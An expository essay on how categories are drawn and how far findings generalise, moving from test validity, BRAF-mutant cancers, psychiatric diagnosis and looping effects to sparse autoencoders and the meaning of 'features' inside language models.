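Test scores can show the expected correlations even if the attribute the test is named after doesn't exist. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, therefore proposed a simpler definition, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, researchers should spend less time correlating the attribute with other attributes and more time finding out how it produces the scores.

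A barometer shows the difference between measuring something and predicting it. Its readings correlate with the storms that follow, so a sailor can use them as a forecast. But air pressure moves the needle, and a storm that hasn't happened yet can't, so the barometer is a valid measure of air pressure and only a useful sign of storms. Correlations alone, however many, would not distinguish a measure from a sign.

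Borsboom and colleagues are right about what it means to measure something. Under their definition, a psychologist who wants to know whether anxiety exists and affects the scores still has to start from older evidence like Cronbach and Meehl's correlations. The definition also demands more than prediction does, because it requires a single attribute that causes every score. Premise 3 requires only that the cases have some common ground, which may be weaker. A counsellor can use a test just to predict, as the sailor uses the barometer, but she then has less idea of when its predictions will fail.

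### One mutation in many cancers

Doctors have traditionally classified cancers by the organ in which they start. Genetic testing made it possible to classify them by mutation instead. The gene BRAF codes for a protein in a chain of signals that tells cells to grow, and mutations at a site called V600 leave the signal permanently on. About half of skin melanomas have such a mutation. The drug vemurafenib blocks the altered protein and shrinks tumours in about half of melanoma patients with the most common V600 mutation. V600 mutations also occur in many other types of cancer, usually in fewer than 5% of cases. If the mutation drives these cancers, the same drug should help.

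Hyman, Puzanov and colleagues tested this in a basket trial, which admits patients by mutation regardless of where their cancer began (*Vemurafenib in Multiple Nonmelanoma Cancers with BRAF V600 Mutations*, 2015). They treated 122 patients at 23 centres. For solid tumours, a response meant that the total diameter of the measured tumours had shrunk by at least 30%. Before the trial, they set 15% as a low response rate and 45% as a high one. The five main groups that received vemurafenib alone had these results.

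| Cancer | Responses | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-small-cell lung cancer | 8 of 19 | 42% | 20–67% |
| Erdheim–Chester disease or Langerhans'-cell histiocytosis (rare disorders of immune cells) | 6 of 14 | 43% | 18–71% |
| Anaplastic thyroid cancer | 2 of 7 | 29% | 4–71% |
| Bile-duct cancer | 1 of 8 | 12% | under 1–53% |
| Colorectal cancer | 0 of 10 | 0% | |

Altogether, 17 of these 58 patients (29%) responded, but the average of a mixed class is a poor guide to its parts. The groups are small, so chance could explain some of the differences, but it is unlikely to explain the contrast between lung and colorectal cancer. If eight responses had fallen at random among the 29 patients with those two cancers, the probability that all eight would be in lung patients is just under 2%. An earlier trial had also found vemurafenib ineffective against colorectal cancer.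 For thyroid and bile-duct cancer, the intervals are too wide to tell whether the drug works as well as it does for lung cancer.

Pooling all the groups assumes that tissue makes no difference, while analysing each group separately ignores any information one group provides about another. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* uses this trial to compare intermediate methods. One of them assigns each group a probability of belonging with the others rather than standing alone. The gardener who was unsure whether two species of seed had the same germination rate faced the same problem.

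*Agnostic Administration of Targeted Anticancer Drugs* gives a biological explanation for the colorectal result. Colorectal tumours, unlike melanomas, have large amounts of a receptor called EGFR, which starts another cascade of signals when a drug blocks BRAF. Hyman and colleagues had suspected this, so they gave 27 other colorectal patients vemurafenib with cetuximab, an antibody against EGFR. Only one of the 26 they could assess responded, though about half had some tumour shrinkage, and 12 of the 27 had already received drugs of cetuximab's type.

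Later drug combinations worked much better. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2026), fully approved another BRAF inhibitor, encorafenib, with cetuximab and chemotherapy for colorectal cancer with the most common V600 mutation. In the main trial, 61% of patients on the combination responded, compared with 40% on standard treatment, and median survival was 30.3 months versus 15.1. Four years earlier, the FDA (2022) had approved a different pair of drugs for nearly any solid tumour with that mutation, but had excluded colorectal cancer because of its known resistance.

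Lefkovits, McLean and colleagues (2026), in *BRAF-targeted therapy in non-melanomatous BRAF-mutant tumours*, reviewed 36 studies with 3,141 patients. Only three were randomised, so the reported response rates may be too high, but they still vary between tissues and even within one organ. In a trial of one pair of drugs, 69% of patients with slow-growing gliomas, a type of brain tumour, responded, compared with 33% of those with fast-growing gliomas. Lefkovits and colleagues conclude that the mutation is a "conditional biomarker", whose meaning depends on the tissue, the tumour's other mutations and the available drug combinations.

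"BRAF-mutated cancer" is therefore a better category than "jade", but fewer findings carry over from one case to another than many doctors hoped. The tumours share an altered protein, and a chemist who learns how a drug attaches to that protein in lung cells can expect the same in the colon. How the tumour then responds depends on the rest of the cell, which differs between tissues. A shared cause produces similar effects only where the other conditions for those effects are also similar. Hyman and colleagues concluded that doctors cannot entirely replace classification by organ with classification by mutation. Doctors still need to classify by mutation too, since they have no reason to prescribe vemurafenib for a lung cancer that lacks the BRAF mutation.

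### Psychiatric diagnosis

Psychiatrists have no equivalent of the BRAF test for most of their categories. In 1970 the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed five ways to check whether a diagnosis is valid.

1. Clinical description: the patients have a recognisable set of symptoms, perhaps with a typical age of onset.
2. Laboratory studies: chemical, physiological, anatomical or psychological tests give similar results across the patients.
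3. Delimitation from other disorders: the criteria exclude people who probably have something else.
4. Follow-up: the patients' illnesses take a similar course, and few of them later turn out to have a different disorder.
5. Family study: the same disorder is unusually common among close relatives.

Doctors can make a diagnosis without knowing how the patient will be in five years. If patients with the same diagnosis then have similar outcomes, the category has some of what Hempel called systematic import. Robins and Guze used their criteria to split schizophrenia. They concluded from published studies of outcomes and families that patients who recovered well had a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia.

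The DSM-III adopted explicit criteria ten years later, but explicit criteria don't guarantee that the patients who meet them are alike. For major depression, the current American manual requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. There are 227 combinations of symptoms that qualify, and two patients with the diagnosis can have only one symptom in common. No laboratory test yet confirms that they have the same illness.

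Psychiatric disorders also occur together, which is known as comorbidity, much more often than one would expect if they were separate diseases. In a large American survey that Ronald Kessler and colleagues published in 2005, about 45% of people who had had a mental disorder in the past year met the criteria for at least two. One disorder may cause another, as diabetes can cause kidney disease. But some comorbidity may be a jangle, in which two names refer to the same condition. The criteria for depression and for generalised anxiety disorder both include poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating, so a patient can receive both diagnoses partly because of the same symptoms.

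Many researchers would replace the categories with dimensions, as Hempel thought might happen. The best-known scheme, the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology of 2017, groups symptoms that occur together into broad spectra and gives each patient a position on them. Depression and anxiety become neighbouring parts of one spectrum, so their overlap is no longer surprising. In 2020, Nick Haslam and colleagues reviewed statistical searches for natural breaks between patients and everyone else. Findings in favour of a dimension outnumbered findings in favour of a category by about five to one. Doctors would still have to decide whom to treat, but they could choose a threshold at which the benefits of treatment outweigh its harms, as they do for blood pressure.

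Borsboom helped develop a more radical alternative, the network theory, which holds that symptoms cause one another. A person who can't sleep becomes tired, then can't concentrate, then falls behind at work and feels worthless. This can happen without a hidden disease causing all the symptoms. If the theory is correct, a depression questionnaire is not a valid measure of one underlying attribute by Borsboom's own definition, because no such attribute produces the answers.

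Data on people's symptoms at a single moment can't easily show whether the symptoms cause one another or share a common cause, because both can produce the same correlations. An experiment can provide better evidence. In 2017 Daniel Freeman and colleagues reported a trial in which they offered treatment for insomnia to half of 3,755 students who slept badly. Those who received the offer slept better and also had somewhat less paranoia and fewer hallucinations, so poor sleep appears to be one of the causes of these other symptoms. The effects on paranoia and hallucinations were small, so these symptoms could also have other causes. Premise 3 also holds for network theory. If patients are alike because the same symptoms lead to one another in each of them, they have these causal links in common, which Boyd's account of property clusters already allowed for.

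Genetic research has given some support to merging categories. In December 2025 Andrew Grotzinger and colleagues published a comparison of 14 psychiatric disorders, based on more than a million cases. Five underlying factors accounted for about two thirds of the genetic risk on average. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder shared one factor, and depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder shared another. But disorders that share genetic risk may still need separate categories for some purposes, such as choosing a treatment. Lithium, a standard drug for bipolar disorder, does little by itself for schizophrenia.

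Official diagnosis in 2026 is still mostly categorical, with some dimensions. The current American manual dates from 2022 and retains the familiar disorders. The World Health Organization's current classification, which took effect the same year, replaced most types of personality disorder with a rating of severity. In January 2026 a committee of the American Psychiatric Association published proposals for a future manual that would keep diagnoses but also record biological factors and features common to several disorders. This direction is reasonable because a diagnosis may predict some outcomes well and others badly, and a psychiatrist who has recorded only the diagnosis can't tell which patients differ.

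### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, test whether to split a category by looking for a double dissociation. If each of two capacities can change while the other stays intact, that is evidence that they are distinct. Researchers now apply the same test to language models.

The classic pair of patients had opposite memory impairments. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, known for decades as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of new events, and he did not recognise doctors who had worked with him for years. Yet he could repeat a short string of digits about as well as most people. Around 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described K.F., a patient with damage to the left side of his brain. He could reliably repeat only one or two digits that he heard,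 but he learned lists of words normally over repeated trials. Psychologists took the pair as strong evidence that short-term and long-term memory are distinct.

H.M.'s case alone would not have been enough, because forming a lasting memory might just be harder than repeating digits. If both tasks draw on one resource, and forming a lasting memory takes 70 units while repeating digits takes 30, then damage that reduces the supply from 100 to 50 will impair lasting memory and spare digit repetition. But no reduction can impair digit repetition and spare lasting memory, which is the pattern K.F. showed, so his case rules out this explanation.

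A double dissociation, in which one patient does poorly at one task but not a second and another patient shows the reverse, doesn't rule out every explanation that involves a single system. In the 1990s David Plaut showed this with an artificial neural network that read words. Damage to one set of connections made it worse at abstract words such as "tact", and damage to another made it worse at concrete words such as "bed". The network had no separate part for either type of word. Its connections contributed to both, but in different proportions. A clinic that tests hundreds of patients will also find some with lopsided scores by luck alone, and neuropsychologists are more likely to write about those patients than about the rest. Shallice warned that it is a fallacy to infer separate modules from double dissociations, even though damage to a mind with separate modules should produce them.

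Even a sound dissociation may produce poorly drawn categories. K.F. did better with digits he saw than with digits he heard, so his problem was not with short-term memory as a whole. Later researchers divided short-term memory as well.

But the weakness matters less for inference than for theories of how the brain is built. A therapist who knows about K.F. should not conclude from a patient's poor digit span that he will be unable to learn his new address. This holds whether the difference is due to two mechanisms or one complicated mechanism.

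### Looping effects

Unlike tumours, people may change because someone classifies them. In 1995 Ian Hacking called the result a looping effect. Experts describe a type of person, and then those people and others around them hear the description and begin to act differently. The description no longer fits, so the experts revise it, and the process can start again.

Hacking's main example was multiple personality. The diagnosis was very rare until the 1970s, when a bestselling book and a television film made one patient, "Sybil", famous. By the mid-1980s North American psychiatrists had diagnosed thousands of people. Earlier patients had usually had two or three personalities, but a dozen or more became common. Therapists who expected further personalities asked for them, and patients knew from books and television what the condition was supposed to look like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia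 of Philosophy, this may be a case in which people's belief in a kind helps to bring its members into existence.

A category subject to looping can still describe real cases. Hacking contrasted child abuse with satanic ritual abuse, two categories that both have a social history. Paediatricians in Denver introduced the modern category of child abuse in 1961, and its meaning shifted as lawmakers, police and social workers took it up, but investigators found real abused children. An inquiry in Britain in the 1990s examined reported cases of satanic ritual abuse and found no evidence to support any of them.

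In 2004 the philosopher Rachel Cooper challenged the argument that a category can't be a kind if its members keep changing in response to it. She objected that other kinds change under human influence too. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and biologists still study them as kinds. Hacking answered that bacteria respond to what people do to them, not to what people call them. That is a real difference in how the members change, but it doesn't affect whether they are alike at a given time.

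A shared label can even make cases alike. If patients and therapists have learned the same description of multiple personality, the patients will be alike partly because of that description. A psychiatrist who has seen twenty of them then has good grounds to expect certain things of the next patient from the same city, but not of patients in a country where nobody has heard of the diagnosis, or of patients thirty years later.

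Looping thus limits how far findings generalize, some more than others. Hacking suggested that autism might be both a condition unaffected by how it is labelled and a category that people respond to. If he is right, a finding about its biology may hold for decades, while a finding about how autistic people live and describe themselves may be out of date within a few years. Researchers can look for this difference by comparing people who grew up before and after a diagnosis became widely known.

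## Features: the categories used for what is inside a language model

Researchers who study the inside of a language model can observe far more than psychiatrists can. They can record every number the model computes, rerun the model on the same text, and change a single number to see what difference it makes. But they still have to decide which patterns in those numbers belong together. They usually call such a pattern, or what it represents, a "feature", and they disagree about what a feature is and whether each model has one correct list of them.

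A language model divides text into tokens, which are mostly words and parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces an activation, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 numbers. A single neuron, the unit that computes one of these numbers, often responds to several unrelated topics, although researchers once hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing. According to the superposition hypothesis, a popular explanation, a model represents far more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions in which the numbers rise and fall together. There are so many directions that some have to overlap.

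### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network meant to recover these directions. It rewrites each activation in two steps as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

1. The encoder turns the activation x into a list f with one value for each item in the dictionary: f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc). The SAE learns the numbers in W_enc and b_enc, and σ replaces negative or small results with zero. Each item is a latent, and a latent is active if its value is above zero.
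2. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its value and adds up the results: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. The directions are the columns of W_dec, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following sum as small as possible over millions of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is the sparsity penalty, often the sum of the latents' values, and λ sets its weight. Some designs drop the penalty and instead fix the number of latents that can be active. An SAE for GPT-2 small can have 49,152 latents, with about 42 active on a typical token.

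Researchers don't specify in advance which properties an SAE's latents should represent. They label the latents after training, by reading the passages on which each one is most active or by asking another language model to do so. A label such as "legal citations" is therefore a hypothesis about what those passages have in common, and it implies that the latent will also be active on legal citations nobody has examined yet.

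Choosing a penalty also means choosing what counts as a good description. A dictionary with more directions than the activation has numbers can represent the same activation exactly in infinitely many ways, and the penalty favours those that use few latents or small values.

### Three meanings of "feature"

In the most ambitious sense of the term, a feature is a variable in the algorithm that the network carries out. Finding features would then be like recovering a program's variables from its compiled code. But a network may not have one clean algorithm to recover, and so far researchers have confidently identified such variables only in small networks trained on simple tasks. Even there it can take several attempts. Researchers studying a network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, first established that one layer multiplied sines and cosines. They then guessed that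 it did this by approximating squares, and only later found that it was approximating an integral.

In practice, most researchers use a weaker definition, calling a property of the input a feature if the model represents it and changing the representation changes the model's behaviour in a sensible way. "This text is in French" is a feature in this sense if strengthening the corresponding direction makes the model write French. In theoretical work, features are often just inputs that the theorist makes up and feeds to a small network to study how the network stores them. Because the theorist chose the features, there is no question of which ones are real.

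Many papers also use "feature" for the latents of an SAE, which can lead to the jingle fallacy. A reader who hears that an SAE found 16,000 features may conclude that the model uses 16,000 variables. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines a latent as a learned component of an SAE, and a feature as a property of the model's representations or behaviour that latents may capture.

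### Eggs and cubes

A toy example shows how these meanings can conflict. Suppose a network sorts pictures into red eggs, red cubes, blue eggs and blue cubes, and one of its layers has an activation of two numbers. The first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. Because a latent's value can't be negative, an SAE needs four latents to describe the pictures by their properties, which is the same number it needs to describe them as whole objects.

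| Picture | Activation | Active latents, by property | Active latent, by object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (1, 1) | red, cube | red cube |
| Red egg | (1, −1) | red, egg | red egg |
| Blue cube | (−1, 1) | blue, cube | blue cube |
| Blue egg | (−1, −1) | blue, egg | blue egg |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so their training losses differ only in the penalty. If every direction has length one and the penalty is λ times the sum of the latents' values, the penalty per picture is 2λ in the property dictionary and √2 × λ, about 1.41λ, in the object dictionary. Training therefore favours the object dictionary, regardless of how the rest of the network uses the activation.

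Now suppose the later layers do use colour and shape separately, perhaps because an engineer set their weights by hand. If features are the variables of the algorithm, the features are colour and shape, and the SAE has missed them. In the weaker sense, "red cube" is a feature too, because it is a property of the picture, and strengthening its direction makes the network answer "red cube". If the researcher had only twenty pictures, a dictionary with one latent for each picture would also describe everything she had seen.

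The descriptions lead to different expectations about new cases. A researcher who knows that the network handles colour separately from shape has some reason to expect it to register the colour of a red pyramid, while a researcher who knows only how it handles four kinds of object has much less reason to expect this.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would settle which description is right. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They made it precise by defining a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

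To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They then moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they called stitching. They compared latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In 768 dimensions, two random directions nearly always score within 0.1 of zero. Adding latents that scored below 0.7 against every latent in the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstructions, so these latents carried information it lacked. Adding latents that scored above 0.7 usually made the reconstructions worse because it duplicated information, but these latents could replace the similar ones in the smaller SAE.

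For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in an SAE with 768 had a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The smaller SAE's error was 2.70 on inputs where the "make sure" latent was inactive and 3.29 where it was active, a rise of 0.59. The larger SAE's error rose by only 0.29. In the larger SAE, 657 latents had no close counterpart in the smaller one.

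Larger dictionaries are more complete, but Leask and colleagues found that the latents in them are often not atomic. They trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four more basic ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein was a combination of directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A latent for rugby included sports, Ireland and words that begin with R. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

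This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain compounds, but weaker evidence about GPT-2 itself. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions it was rewriting. It also limits how many of its latents can be active, so the pressure toward sparsity that distorts an ordinary SAE could distort its list of parts too. And a model could use "Einstein" as a single unit in its computations even if the direction for Einstein is roughly a sum of others. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

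### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, general latents tend to split into more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. A small SAE may have one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks and none for punctuation in general. This resembles the decision to divide jade into jadeite and nephrite, except that here the general category may have been a good one. If the model treats all punctuation alike for some purpose, a researcher using the larger dictionary will not find the category she needs to describe this.

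Feature absorption is more misleading, because the general latent remains but misses some of the cases it should cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one was active on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Sue" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", because a separate latent now represented that name. Anyone who had tested the general latent on a dozen other female names would have expected it to be active on "Lily" too.

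The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose the activation for "Lily" has strength 3 in the direction for female words and strength 4 in a perpendicular direction specific to "Lily". Two separate latents would have values of 3 and 4, which sum to 7. A single latent that points in the combined direction needs a value of only √(3² + 4²) = 5. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a model with two latents that penalties computed on one input at a time always reward this kind of merging. A limit on the number of active latents has the same effect, since one latent replaces two. The gap at "Lily" is therefore not evidence that the language model treats "Lily" differently from "Sue".

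### The same data and a different seed

An SAE's training starts from random numbers set by a seed. If SAEs uncovered a model's true features, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Because the order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder directions as when matched by decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

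By this standard, 42% of the latents recurred for Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% for the much larger Llama 3 8B, whose SAEs had about 131,000 latents each. The share of an SAE's latents that appeared in no other SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were added. With nine SAEs for Pythia, it was still about 35%. Many of these unshared latents were easy to interpret, including one for "the" and similar words in legal and other formal language. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE's dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

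The share of latents in common depends on the type of SAE as well as on the model. It fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Earlier studies had found more than 90% of latents in common for GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and an older SAE design that turned out to be more stable.

To examine more closely which latents recur, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Most latents reappeared either in nearly all the other SAEs or in almost none, and the average rate of recurrence was about 75%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and let several latents share one counterpart.

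Removing some of the stable latents damaged the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents were also more often about spelling than meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4%, compared with 32%.

Taken together, the unstable latents filled much the same region of the activation space from one seed to the next, although their individual directions differed, so they were not just noise. This can happen with the eggs and cubes if they also come in two sizes, recorded by a third number in the activation. One seed might lead to separate directions for colour, shape and size, and another to directions for whole objects, such as large red cubes. Each object direction would have a cosine similarity of only 1/√3, or about 0.58,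 with the nearest property directions. No latents would match at a threshold of 0.7, yet both dictionaries would describe the same three-dimensional space. A finding about that space, such as that the model does not use it when answering arithmetic questions, would hold for both dictionaries, while a finding about one direction might not.

A good label doesn't prove that a latent reflects something the model learned. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models whose weights were still random, and Gerasimov and colleagues report that these SAEs also yielded latents with plausible automatic descriptions. An untrained model still receives real text, and its activations differ from one word to another, so a latent can be active on "dog" and nothing else. A researcher can learn about English and SAEs from such a latent, but hardly anything about what training did to the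 model. The untrained model therefore serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial, and only what researchers find in the trained model beyond what they find in the untrained one can count as a result of training.

### When two latents are the same feature

All these shares depend on a rule for when two latents match, and most studies have compared the latents' directions. Suvorikova and colleagues describe three measures of similarity. Decoder similarity is the cosine between the two directions. Activation similarity measures how far the two latents are active on the same inputs and in the same proportions. Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when a researcher removes each latent's contribution.

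They then prove that two latents can have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or the reverse, even in SAEs that reconstruct every activation perfectly. For the first case, suppose an activation always lies along one direction and varies only in its strength z, which might represent how angry a text is. One latent could cover every case where z is at most 2, and another every case where z is above 2. They have the same direction, so their decoder similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0. For the reverse case, suppose the activation is always z times the sum of two directions at right angles. If a separate latent covers each direction, both latents have the value z on every input, so their activation similarity is 1, but their decoder similarity is 0.

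Causal similarity can differ from both. Suppose two directions share a large component, and one adds a small perpendicular component, a tenth as long, while the other subtracts it. Their cosine similarity is 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98, well above the usual threshold of 0.7. But if the later layers respond only to the small component, removing one latent pushes the output in the opposite direction from removing the other. If weakening one latent made a model more polite, an engineer who weakened its match in another SAE for the same purpose would make the model ruder.

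These cases are constructed. When Leask and colleagues compared real latents from two of their GPT-2 dictionaries, decoder similarity and activation similarity agreed closely for latents with a cosine above 0.5. Decoder similarity also takes much less computation. But the proofs show that the agreement depends on the particular SAEs, so researchers have to check for it. "The same feature", like "similar" in Goodman's account, is incomplete until someone specifies in what respect. A researcher who wants to carry over a finding about one latent's effects to another needs the two latents to match in their effects.

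Matches can also be partial. Suvorikova and colleagues weight each latent by its average squared activation, then redistribute one dictionary's total weight over the other's so that, overall, weight moves between latents with activations as similar as possible. In one pair of SAEs, each dictionary had a latent that was most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this was only 55% of the weight the second received. The first latent is nearly contained in the second, so a simple yes or no to whether they are the same would be misleading.

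Rarely used latents again caused a disproportionate share of the disagreement. In the larger models tested, the latents making up the last 10% of the weight produced 28–40% of the total mismatch between seeds.

### Effects, and recurrence across models

Some of the best evidence that latents are not arbitrary comes from steering, in which researchers change a latent's value and watch what the model does. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at a high value, the model brought the bridge into answers on almost any subject. If the latent were only a by-product of the SAE's training, changing it would be unlikely to have an effect that so closely matched the mentions that activate it.

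Steering shows that a direction affects the model's output, but it doesn't show that the model uses that direction as a single unit. In the network for eggs and cubes, strengthening the "red cube" direction makes the network answer "red cube" even if the later layers handle colour and shape separately, because it changes the numbers for both at once. So successful steering supports calling the direction a feature in the weaker sense, but doesn't settle whether it is one in the ambitious sense.

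Other evidence comes from comparing different models. According to the universality hypothesis, networks trained separately on similar tasks learn similar features. In 2024 Michael Lan and colleagues paired latents from SAEs for different language models by how closely their activations matched, and found that the paired latents were also arranged in similar ways within their dictionaries. The same year, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued for the stronger Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks improve, even those for images and those for text converge on one shared representation of the world. They tested this on captioned pictures by checking whether items that were near neighbours in an image model were also near neighbours in a language model. Better language models matched image models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1.

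Critics have questioned both the measurements and the conclusions drawn from them. Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even without any real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, although networks still tended to represent the same items as close neighbours. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same random seed for every SAE in its public collection, Gemma Scope, so earlier success in matching latents between layers of Gemma 2 models may be partly due to the seed.

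Even complete convergence between networks would not determine a single dictionary of features. If the distances between pictures were identical in two networks, one researcher could describe the arrangement by colour and shape and another by whole objects, because rotating the axes does not change the distances. The theorem about natural latents might solve this problem, since it guarantees that certain hidden variables translate between models, but someone would first have to show that a network's features meet the theorem's conditions.

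Convergence matters more for prediction. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and this common cause is a good reason to expect that a direction for French in one model will have a counterpart in another. That reason does not apply to a model trained only on protein sequences.

### Dictionaries with levels

If splitting and absorption come from the way SAEs learn, a different training method might prevent them. Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls because its dictionary contains a series of smaller ones, each inside the next. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors from all these dictionaries. The smallest has to reconstruct the activations as well as it can using only its own latents, so they have to cover general properties such as "punctuation". The latents added in larger dictionaries can then specialise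 without leaving gaps in the general ones.

They tested the design on artificial data in which some properties occurred only together with more general ones. An ordinary SAE absorbed the general properties, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered nearly all the directions that had generated the data. On Google's model Gemma 2 2B, it had much less absorption than standard designs, though its reconstructions were slightly worse. Jin and colleagues address the same problem with an extra penalty, computed over many inputs together, that rises when one property is spread over several similar latents. They report less splitting and absorption with no loss in reconstruction.

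Researchers also need a way to tell which latents belong under which. A common test counts latent A as the parent of latent B if A is active whenever B is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test links unrelated latents. A latent mainly active on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", counted as the parent of a latent for political words, such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was also very weakly active on those words. Another latent, active on about 20% of all tokens and with no discernible meaning, counted as the parent of many unrelated latents. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct whatever the child represents, which rules out the political latent as a child of the time latent.

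These designs make dictionaries more useful and show that SAEs can avoid absorption. It is less clear whether they identify a model's own features more accurately. Artificial data provide a clear test only because the researchers chose the true features, and nobody has such a list for Gemma. The designs also assume that properties are organised in a particular way. In a Tree SAE, each latent has at most one parent, but "Lily" is a female name and also, without its capital, a flower. If a model treats it as both, a tree-shaped dictionary has to leave out one of these relationships or represent "Lily" twice.

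### Judging features by what they can do

Since no list of true features exists to check against, many researchers prefer to test how well SAEs perform practical tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. In the detection task, a method had to recognise texts that contained a given concept. Its score was the probability that it ranked a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. In the steering task, a method had to make the model work the concept into its answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and a zero on any of these made the overall score zero.

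| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking a model in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest of these methods, averages the activations for texts with the concept, averages those for texts without it, and uses the direction from one average to the other. It beat the SAEs at both detection and steering. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, was among the best methods for detection but worse than the SAEs at steering. A direction that is good for recognising a concept can therefore be poor for producing it.

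The last row suggests that the descriptions of the SAEs' concepts were a large part of the problem. These were automatic descriptions from a public website, Neuronpedia. When Wu and colleagues ignored them and used labelled examples to choose the latent that best separated the texts, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Many of the dictionaries evidently contained a suitable latent with the wrong description.

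Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that the SAEs could steer much better than this with proper labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and on few others. From each site they kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag, after removing rare tags and latents that seemed to have little influence on the model's output. With these pairs, steering came close to LoRA on several sites. It still fell short of prompting, which is a demanding standard because the model was trained to follow instructions.

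They were surprised that the influence test made little difference. Latents they chose only for matching a tag also tended to make the model write about the tag's topic. A correlation in one set of posts thus led to successful predictions about an intervention, and this sort of further likeness among members distinguishes a kind from a mere list.

The two studies address slightly different questions, though. AxBench starts from a list of concepts and measures how well each method handles them. The reply starts from the latents that best fit some tag, and it uses simpler topics, which also raised the scores for prompting. The reply shows that an SAE contains some very good latents, which matters to a researcher exploring an unfamiliar model. But an engineer who needs to control one specific behaviour has no guarantee that the SAE has a latent for it, and she would do better to try a prompt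 first.

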